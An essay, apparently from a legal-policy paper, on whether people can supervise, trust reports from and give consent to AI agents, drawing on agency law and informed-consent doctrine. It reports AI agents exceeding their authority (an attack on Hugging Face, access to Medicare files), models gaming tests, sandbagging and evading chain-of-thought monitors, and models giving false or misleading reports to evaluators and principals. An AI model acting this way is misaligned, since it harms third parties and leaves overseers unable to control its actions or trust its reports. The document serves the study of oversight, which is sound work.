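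Yet the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, called reverts, fell slightly. The share that developers eventually merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

The company may have lost little from the change. Reviewers had already been approving about half of pull requests without comment, and it is unclear how many faults they caught in those reviews. The quality of the code apparently stayed about the same, as it would if AI reviewers found as many problems as people had.

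Flat rates could also mean that a company has stopped looking for faults. Developers can't revert a fault until somebody notices it, and the merge rate is less informative if reviewers have become more lenient. These measures also cover a short period, so they miss defects that surface later and code that becomes hard to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but this could support either reading because the records don't show whether they fixed old faults or new ones.

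He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the data support that much. The first reading may well be right about the code, but it does not help a principal who is supposed to know what her agent is doing. Whatever the AI reviewers caught, people at the company knew less about their own software than they had a year earlier. The company was also close to a best case, because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and its management wanted them to succeed.

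### Other projects

Public code shows a similar but less uniform decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. The number of human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no detectable AI involvement. AI-assisted pull requests were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the study's term, apparently for people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. In projects active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40 per cent.

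*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79 per cent of merged pull requests by a human working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although a cautious project would presumably scrutinise core members' changes less.

Reviewers do not seem to trust AI code more than human code, however; they just have far more of it to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those written by people, even though developers merged them faster. Likewise, He and colleagues found about 9 per cent more human comments on AI-authored pull requests than on comparable ones by the same author in the same month.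 Comment counts can overstate human oversight, though, since review bots wrote about half of all the comments at He and colleagues' company.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

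The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day on average. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first complete draft took about two days, though none of it worked yet.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* advises reviewers to read fewer than 500 lines an hour. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,071 hours, or 134 eight-hour days, to read all 535,496 lines. Keeping up with 48,700 lines a day would take about 97 hours of reading a day, or 12 people working full time. At their peak of about 1,300 lines a minute, the agents wrote more in one minute than a reviewer could read in two and a half hours.

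Even these figures are too low, because they are based on the old code. The new version added more than a million lines, which would take one person at least 2,000 hours to read, or about a working year. Sumner had estimated that a small team would need a year to do the whole translation by hand.

He did not try to read all the code. He read the guide the agents used to translate each pattern, tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448, and watched the agents' output for signs of trouble. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions and had the agents redo the work. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line, with instructions to find reasons it would fail. He also relied on Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks on what the program does.

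The tests suited this job unusually well because they were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version of Bun as they had on the old one. They checked that the new version gave the expected result in each tested situation. They could not show how it behaved in untested situations, or whether anyone on the team understood the new code. The team had run the same tests on every change to the old version, along with a tool for detecting memory errors, and still kept finding crashes and memory leaks. That was Sumner's reason for moving to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors automatically.

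The result seems to work. In July 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. A person can therefore get good work from agents whose output they could not read. But Sumner knew exactly what he wanted because the old Bun already did it, whereas the wholesaler's owner had no earlier set of 3,000 good contracts to compare with her agent's.

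### Planting a dangerous command

None of these records measures how often supervisors miss something that is definitely wrong. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In a test environment, Claude Code asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

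Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The same article reports that Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it let through. These figures imply that adding the testers as a second line of defence would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers caught around 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. The second figure is rough because it rests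 on just six cases, but it suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to spot.

There are good reasons to be careful with these results. Anthropic designed the study and was promoting the product that did better in it. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and people guarding their employer's database might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive. The article also doesn't report the experiment's false alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked nearly every command would catch most of the dangerous ones too.

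Even if the true figure at work were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would still get through. The test was also easy in one respect, because the commands were so clearly dangerous that testers could recognize them just by reading them, without being better programmers than Claude.

A rate like this would badly weaken the checks that look most practical. A sample of about 215 contracts would give the wholesaler's owner a 95 per cent chance of finding a pledge only if she recognised every pledge she saw. If she noticed each one with a probability of only 13.6 per cent, her chance would fall to roughly one in three. She would have to read about 1,600 contracts, which would take her 53 days, to get back to 95 per cent. The rate for contracts may differ from the rate for shell commands, so the exact figures matter less than how quickly sampling loses its value when the reader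 is tired.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent of the sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent under the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, a model graded the harm, and the sample contained only flagged sessions.

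Inattention of this kind is a familiar problem. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with machines, called relying too much on automation "misuse". The automation in question was then mostly in cockpits and control rooms.

### Finding out afterwards

A principal who misses an agent's action when it happens may still discover it later, but if the delay is too long, revoking the agent's authority may no longer help.

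From 11 to 13 July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, the agents' principal and one of the best-equipped AI companies in the world, did not trace the attack to them until 20 July, a week after it ended.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour in August. It counted about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. At one minute per message or file, a person would need nearly 1,170 hours to read them all, slightly more than one reader would need for the whole of the old Bun. METR could count the messages afterwards,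 so a record of them clearly existed, but OpenAI had no person or system following it at the time.

Another case took longer to discover. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, which was too late to prevent the access by stopping the agent.

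We cannot tell from two incidents how often agents exceed their authority. The incidents also give a biased picture of how long discovery takes, because only discovered incidents are recorded. Others may have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### What the law expects of an overseer

Agency law does not require a principal to be competent to supervise her agent, but the EU's AI Act requires this of the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems for recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.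 Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

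A company that relied on a person to approve every command would have a hard time arguing that its oversight was effective under Article 14, given how the testers performed. But the Article does not require approval of every action. Anthropic urges regulators not to require it either, and to ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a rule, but its figures on prompts and plans support it. The harder part would be to show that the overseer can intervene in time, which OpenAI could not do in July.

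Article 14 also faces the circular problem that Crootof, Kaminski and Price see in having humans monitor systems built to outperform them. If the overseer could reliably tell when the system was wrong, there would be less reason to use the system. Neither training nor Article 14's requirement that overseers understand the system solves this problem. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price add that institutions also keep a human in the process for other purposes, such as having someone to hold accountable. An organisation could therefore appoint an overseer who takes the blame for errors but cannot catch them.

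Most of the failures in this section do not yet involve that circle. The testers could have recognised a dangerous command, and the reviewers studied by He and colleagues could have read more of the code with more time. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that organisations can reduce these problems of speed, volume and attention by giving people fewer and better-chosen decisions. The low detection rates so far come from this easier case, and there is much less evidence about how people perform when the agent is also better at the job than they are.

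An overseer may also know things that a more skilled agent does not. When users interrupted Claude, they most often did so to supply context or a correction. The wholesaler's owner, for example, might object to the pledges because she had already promised the stock in her warehouse to a customer, even if she were no better at negotiating than her agent. But she would first have to find out that the agent had made the pledges.

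## Can a principal judge what an AI agent reports?

The owner would learn about the pledges most simply if the agent told her. Section 8.11 of the Restatement would require a human agent to make a reasonable effort to do so, and Kolt notes that agents also owe the principal a general duty of honesty. These duties protect her only if the agent knows what it did and why, and reports it truthfully in terms she can understand.

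The principal also has reason to want the report because, under section 5.03, the law treats her as knowing what her agent knows or has reason to know. This applies to her dealings with third parties and to facts that are material to the agent's duties. The Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, calls the general principle "axiomatic" in an opinion excerpted by the American Law Institute. If a human purchasing manager learned that a shipment was faulty but accepted it without telling the owner, the owner might be unable to claim in a dispute with the supplier that she hadn't known. This rule is reasonable if agents usually pass on what they learn. If courts extended it to AI agents that report badly, a principal could be bound by knowledge she never had.

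Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that current AI agents do not meet the conditions for the duty to inform. In their view, the duty presupposes that an agent has reliable access to its own internal states. Without that access, an AI agent cannot reliably tell its principal what it has done, what it knows or how it is reasoning. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, adds a condition about the principal, citing Cohen's 2019 observation that fiduciary duties presuppose "mutual intelligibility" and interaction at a human pace.

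### What an agent knows about its own work

Cheong and colleagues take their main example from an experiment with AI agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make these agents fail. One agent, Ash, had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them demanded that it delete the names from its memory, Ash removed them from its memory files and said "the record is gone". But the names were still in the text of the current conversation, which Ash was also working from. In a separate chat, Ash had also acknowledged knowing the researcher.

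Cheong and colleagues conclude that Ash did not understand the difference between stored files and the current conversation. The original account suggests a slightly different failure. Ash explained the difference accurately once a second researcher challenged it, though by then the explanation looked like an excuse. The agent could evidently produce the right information but had not used it when giving the assurance. Cheong and colleagues point out that human agents have a selfish reason to check before they assure a principal that something is done, while AI agents lack this motive and often lack the means to check.

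The researcher was not Ash's owner, so section 8.11 would not have covered the assurance even if Ash had been human. Shapira and colleagues were also looking for failures, so their study does not measure how common such failures are. But in several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, and a principal who relied on those reports would have been misled.

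Kolt notes that there is no settled way to tell whether Ash "knew" that the names were still there. "Should know" may be easier to apply, because a court could ask what a reasonable agent would have found out, and would not have to look inside the software. Fiduciary law also includes a requirement to inquire and be informed, according to *Knowledge in Fiduciary Relations*, so an agent cannot excuse a false assurance by saying that it never checked. Ash should have known, since the names were in the conversation it was using. But "should know" would be as hard to apply to a superhuman agent as the standard of care.

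An agent's confidence in its conclusions also needs to be accurate. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. In a 2022 study that Cheong and colleagues cite, larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They were less well calibrated on open-ended questions, which are closer to a principal's, and when they had to state their confidence in words. Studies from 2024 found that models often expressed high confidence in wrong answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results may overstate the problem today.

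Some newer findings, however, suggest that agents judge their own abilities poorly. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 14 leading agents in which larger models were in some cases worse at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Another 2026 study found that the amount of text a model processed, which largely determines the cost, could vary thirtyfold between runs of the same coding task, and that models consistently underestimated it beforehand. A principal can limit unpredictable costs by setting a spending cap, but it is harder to protect herself against an agent that does not detect its own failures.

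### The agent's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems to show a principal why an agent acted as it did. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer.

A common test uses misleading hints. Experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is not the model's first answer. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the experimenters check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

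*Lie to Me* (2026) applied this kind of test to reasoning models from several developers. One scoring method, which used an AI judge, rated the reasoning as faithful in 69.7 per cent of cases. Another, based partly on keyword matching, gave 82.6 per cent. The gap between the two was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that invited the model to flatter the user. Models were less likely to be open about hints that exerted social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules.

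The same study found a much larger gap between what models wrote in their reasoning and what they wrote in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Two other models acknowledged it in about 98 per cent of their reasoning texts and in 3 and 5 per cent of their answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword matching, but the gap is far too large to be explained by matching errors.

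This second result probably matters more to a principal, because she usually reads the answer and not the working notes. The purchasing agent might mention all 40 pledges in its notes and none in its report to the owner. The notes would then also help with Kolt's question. A court would treat a human agent's private notes as good evidence of what he knew, and it could treat a model's reasoning in much the same way.

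*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a student who hears that a professor favours B might look harder for reasons to choose B, find a good one, and report it honestly. Its experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The objection is good if we want to know whether the stated reasons are real. It helps the owner less, because she would want to know that a supplier's sales pitch had steered her agent even if the agent had also found genuine reasons to agree.

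Section 8.11 requires the agent to provide facts the principal would want, but not a complete account of the agent's motives. Human experts often cannot explain a hunch either. Unfaithful reasoning therefore may not be a breach of the duty, but it deprives the principal of one way to judge whether a decision was sound.

### Whether the agent tells the truth

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the longest software tasks that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated, by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13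 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

METR could distinguish cheating from real success because it knew what the tasks allowed and had access to the model's raw reasoning, but it could count only the cheating it detected. An ordinary principal might see only that the work had passed its tests. Cheating on a test is not quite the same as lying to a principal, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions may have affected the rate of cheating. But METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged both cheating and fabrication in its own documentation.

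METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse ones. It warned that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might just have learned to avoid detection. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the text before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. The model had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected,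 and it sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks.

Astra may have received fewer flags because it behaves better, because it reveals less, or both. Better behaviour probably explains much of the difference, since OpenAI changed its training to improve behaviour and saw the evasion mostly when it had told the model to evade. But if the monitors rely partly on the model's reasoning, we cannot tell from the number of flags whether it behaves better or reveals less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

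The written reasoning may also become less informative for technical reasons. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile". According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

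### How training on approval can mislead

A principal can also misjudge a report that seems clear to her. One reason is that developers train models on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

People rate a sample of the model's outputs. Asking people about every output would cost too much, so the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then adjust the main model to produce outputs that score highly. This method rewards correctness only indirectly, since it relies on people approving of correct outputs more often than incorrect ones.

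Training on human ratings works when the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they cannot, a wrong answer with a persuasive argument may score higher than a right answer with a clumsy one. Training then reinforces whatever raised the score, which may be a confident tone or selective use of evidence. The model learns to produce work that looks good to the rater, even if neither it nor its developers intended to deceive.

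*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a model's program was correct, and could run their own tests. The experimenters compared judgements of each model's work from before and after its training.

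Training made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. Human approval of their programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. For questions about passages, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent when the reward was based on human judgements of similar answers. That is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random, since the evaluators had only two answers to choose from.

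The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle logical errors. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. In the bonus model described earlier, this corresponds to a rise in *q*, the chance that bad work passes for success, with almost no rise in *p*.

A rough calculation shows how much this reduces the value of a principal's approval. On the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 per cent afterwards. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the principal accepts all the right ones, along with wrong ones at these rates. About 71 per cent of the answers she accepts would be right before training, and about 61 per cent after. If she accepted every answer, 50 per cent would be right.

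Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and gave their evaluators little time. More time would presumably have helped, since the reference answers for the passages came from people without a time limit. The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur in practice, but it is weak evidence of how strongly the mechanism affects today's agents. The mechanism does not depend on a gap in skill between agent and rater, though, and a wider gap would make it even harder for the rater to tell good work from bad.

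### Persuasion by more capable systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compares AI systems with human experts in four experiments, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. The experts included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

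These systems were trying to persuade people, whereas an agent reporting to its principal should be trying to inform her. Still, the results suggest that a principal should not treat her own conviction as much evidence that the agent is right, because a capable agent could probably make a bad decision convincing too. The results do not show that the AI said anything false or that people were wrong to be persuaded.

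The researchers traced the advantage to how much information the AI could supply and how quickly. When they limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, expert humans who had been coached could match it. A principal can set similar limits on the reports she receives.

### Can developers make reports more reliable?

One proposal is to train models to write explanations that a reader can follow and check. If developers reward explanations that readers rate as clear, they are training on approval again, and the model may learn to write explanations that merely seem clear. They could instead reward explanations that help readers reach the right verdict, including rejecting the answer when it is wrong. This requires tasks whose answers the developers already know, and an agent that explains those tasks clearly may not do so for harder ones. The persuasion experiments offer some support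 for short reports, since limits on speed and length removed the AI's advantage over coached experts. But a shorter report leaves more out.

Honesty training would reward models for admitting mistakes and accurately reporting what they did. OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that training can reduce misbehaviour in general, but they do not isolate the effect on honest reporting. Honesty training has the same weakness as training on approval, because graders can reward an honest admission or punish a lie only if they recognise it. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since punishing a model for what it writes there could teach it to hide its intentions.

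Developers would also like to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed programs. It did no better than chance on their own models, which had become misleading through ordinary training. Catching dishonesty that developers trained in deliberately is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch dishonesty that arises unintentionally.

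A third approach is to have software log which files an agent changed, which messages it sent and what it spent, and then generate a report from the log, so that the principal doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. Ash proposed something similar when it offered to show the researcher an automatic list of the changes to its memory file. That list would have been much better evidence than the assurance that the record was gone.

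But it would not have shown that the names were still in the conversation, because it covered only the file. Like the buyers in the credence goods experiment, a principal also cannot tell from a log what the job required. Somebody still has to choose which of the thousands of entries go into the report. An owner who knows that pledges matter can list all 40 with a simple search. Otherwise, she needs someone to summarise the log, and that summary can mislead her in the same ways as the agent's own report.

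### Which failures does the duty to inform cover?

Suppose the purchasing agent falsely reports that it has pledged nothing. A human agent who did this would clearly breach the duties to inform and to be honest. The owner also has a good chance of proving the report false, even if she cannot negotiate as well as the agent, because a search of the contracts would reveal the pledges.

Suppose the agent truthfully reports that it has granted suppliers "junior security interests in present and after-acquired inventory". She may not know what this means, and the wording of section 8.11 does not guarantee that she will. A court might still expect an explanation, as the Illinois court did of the commodities broker, and the agent could say plainly that these suppliers can take her stock if she fails to pay. But the agent might have chosen a clause because of predictions about thousands of suppliers,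 made in a way no human could follow. The duty can require it to give the clearest explanation available, but she would still not understand the choice.

The report of lower costs and punctual deliveries is true and easy to understand, but it omits the pledges. The duty to inform covers this kind of omission. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 models that recommended products to users. Most favoured sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship through omission and framing, without explicit lies. A check for false statements would have missed this concealment, though a duty to disclose material facts would cover it.

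A report on 3,000 contracts that is short enough for the owner to read must omit nearly everything in them, so she depends on the agent to judge what she would want to know. A superhuman agent may also be the only one to see why a fact matters. For example, it might recognise that the new terms, each harmless alone, would let several suppliers cancel together if one of them failed. Leaving this out would breach the agent's duty to inform her, but she would be unlikely to find out, because even a human expert who read every contract might not notice the connection.

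## Can a principal consent to what they cannot evaluate?

Suppose the purchasing agent is honest. Before it acts, it tells the owner everything it thinks she would want to know, in words she can follow, and asks her to agree. She still cannot judge whether its plan is good, so it is not obvious how much her agreement should count.

In agency law, this question arises mainly when an agent wants to do something that would normally be disloyal. Under sections 8.01 to 8.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent may not, for example, take a benefit from a third party, compete with the principal or act for the other side in a deal. Section 8.06 lifts these prohibitions if the principal, after fair disclosure, consents to a specific act or a specified type of act. The agent must disclose the material facts it knows or should know.

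If the purchasing agent also sold for 200 of the owner's suppliers, it would have to tell her and each of those suppliers that it was acting for both sides. She could easily understand the conflict, since an agent that also works for the seller may not push for the lowest price. Estimating what it cost her would be much harder, because she would need to know what terms an agent working only for her would have obtained.

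Under Section 8.06, an agent seeking consent may leave out facts that the principal has shown she already knows or does not wish to know. A principal can therefore choose to consent without knowing all the facts, although the agent must still act in good faith and deal fairly with her.

### General and specific consent

The law does not always require such specific consent. DeMott points out in *Ratification* that a principal may authorise an agent in terms so general that they amount to consent to everything it does on her behalf. She need not approve each deal or set its terms. But consent to a conflict of interest is legally effective only if it identifies at least the type of transaction. Approval after the fact also has to be fairly specific.

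This difference makes sense if a principal needs less detail when her agent is loyal. An owner can leave the terms of 3,000 contracts to an agent that is trying to serve her, because she can expect it to fill the gaps roughly as she would wish. She cannot expect this if the agent has a reason to favour someone else, so the law requires the agent to spell out what she is agreeing to.

AI agents fit this scheme awkwardly. An AI agent with no commission and no other client might still pursue a goal slightly different from its principal's without her knowing. That is a reason to ask for her specific consent more often when the agent is an AI, but specific consent is also the kind she is least able to give.

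H2O's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes a similar rule in corporate law. Shareholders with no personal interest in a deal can approve it even if the directors have one, as long as nobody coerces the shareholders and the directors disclose the material facts. A court then reviews the deal only for waste of the company's assets, not for fairness. But the directors must prove that they disclosed the material facts available to them. Requiring similar proof from companies that provide AI agents would help principals who cannot tell what is missing, though someone would still have to be able to test the proof.

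### A one per cent risk of paralysis

Doctors and lawyers have long had to obtain consent from people who know much less than they do. A classic American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A 19-year-old typist with back pain had an operation on his spine. His surgeon had not mentioned a risk of paralysis, and had told the patient's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The next day the patient fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he had lost nearly all movement below the waist. The surgeon testified that the risk of paralysis was about 1 per cent, even without an injury such as a fall. He thought telling patients this was bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

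The appeal judges ruled that a jury should decide whether the surgeon ought to have disclosed the risk. In their view, a doctor must disclose a risk, or a cluster of risks, if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely find it significant when deciding about the treatment. Both the likelihood and the severity of the harm matter, so even a very small chance of death may be significant. The doctor must also describe any alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment.

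Most courts at the time required only the disclosures that doctors customarily made. The D.C. Circuit rejected this approach because it would let the medical profession decide how much patients could know. But it declined to require literally "full" disclosure, which would be unrealistic for doctors and mostly unnecessary for patients.

The philosopher O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, argues that completely specific consent is an illusion. People can always describe an act in more detail, and too much detail overwhelms even an energetic patient. Consenting to an act under one description also does not automatically mean consenting to it under another. At Alder Hey, a hospital in England, some parents consented to the removal of tissue from their children and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks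 the parents were right as a point of logic. Someone who agrees to one thing does not agree to everything it implies or causes, because they may not see the connection. By the same reasoning, an owner who agrees to "flexible credit terms" has not agreed to pledge her stock, even if all such terms include a pledge.

For O'Neill, consent is meant to ensure that nobody deceives or coerces the patient. She therefore recommends giving patients a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw consent. A patient who stops asking questions has judged that they know enough to decide.

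### What clients have to grasp

According to *Informed Consent in the Practice of Law*, American lawyers took the term "informed consent" and part of its definition from medicine in 2002. The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* defines informed consent as a person's agreement to a proposed course of conduct after the lawyer has adequately explained the material risks and the reasonably available alternatives.

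Lawyers also sometimes ask clients to accept future conflicts of interest, which resembles asking a principal to approve whatever an AI agent may later do. According to a comment in the professional rules published by Washington Courts, such consent is ordinarily effective for a particular type of conflict that the client already knows, but ordinarily ineffective if it is general and open-ended, because the client is unlikely to have understood the risks. The comment treats experienced users of legal services differently. A 2005 ethics opinion, reported in the ABA Journal's *Looking Ahead*, concluded that revisions to the profession's model rules had given lawyers more latitude to seek consent to conflicts.

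The Bar Examiner reports that, under a 2024 ethics opinion, boilerplate consent is not enough when a lawyer wants to enter a client's information into a generative AI tool. The lawyer has to explain why they are using the tool, how it would help the client, what information it would disclose and how others might use that information against the client. It seems the lawyer does not have to explain how the tool generates text.

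Both professions thus require the patient or client to understand what the expert is trying to achieve, the main risks and the alternatives, but not the expert's method. The typist needed to know that the operation was meant to relieve his back pain, that about one patient in a hundred was paralysed, and what would probably happen if he refused, but not how to remove part of a vertebra.

A superhuman agent could often meet this standard. People can usually understand a consequence without understanding what produces it. For example, an owner who could not follow the negotiations can still understand "these suppliers could take your stock." The standard fails only if the consequence itself involves concepts the principal lacks, as the anteater farms did for Conitzer's ants.

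### Who decides which risks are the main ones?

Someone has to choose which risks to disclose, and in medicine the doctor does. The D.C. Circuit accepted this because ordinarily only the doctor can identify the dangers. But if the patient later sues, other doctors can testify about risks the first one left out. The court considered such testimony ordinarily indispensable for identifying risks, but not necessary for deciding whether a risk would matter to a patient, since jurors can judge that.

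With a superhuman agent, people could still do the jurors' part, which is to judge whether a risk matters. If somebody told the wholesaler's owner, or a jury, that several suppliers might cancel together, they could tell that this was important. But there might be no human expert who could testify that the risk existed. In that case, the agent would write the list of risks and also be the only source for it.

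An honest agent might draw up a better list of risks than a doctor would. The D.C. Circuit based its test on a reasonable patient rather than the actual one, partly because a doctor could hardly know what each patient considers important. An AI agent that had worked with the owner for years might know very well what matters to her, and could then tell her about a risk that would worry her but not most other people.

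The same knowledge would help an agent trying to get her to agree. If it had identified 50 risks and had room to mention five, it could choose from more than two million lists, all of them accurate, and pick the one least likely to make her refuse. Developers who trained an agent to obtain approval could produce this behaviour without intending it, just as training on human ratings produced misleading arguments.

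The agent also supplies the alternatives. The owner can always think of one herself, refusing and keeping her present contracts, but she may depend on the agent to estimate what she would lose by refusing. An agent might also withhold a risk because it correctly predicted that she would overreact and reject a good plan. *Canterbury* does not allow doctors to withhold a risk merely because the patient might refuse a treatment they think is necessary, though they may do so if the information itself would endanger the patient.

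The owner could name some risks in advance, such as losing stock or depending on a single supplier, and require the agent to report on each. This would prevent the agent from omitting those risks, but it would not help with risks she had never thought of.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

A principal who relies on the agent for information about the risks and alternatives may keep the right to decide while the agent in effect makes the choice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this situation.

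In the model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look identical at first. Some would be so harmful that choosing at random is worse than doing nothing. The principal investigates and, with probability *E*, learns what every project is worth. The agent learns the same with probability *e*. The principal has formal authority, so she can always overrule the agent.

If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, measures how far the agent's favourite also serves the principal. She accepts the proposal because she expects it to be better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of investigating, she can therefore expect

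*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose *B* is 1, the agent is informed 90 per cent of the time and *α* is 0.6. If the principal is informed half the time, she chooses in 50 per cent of cases and the agent in effect chooses in 45 per cent. In the other 5 per cent, neither knows enough to choose. Her expected value is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.6, or 0.77.

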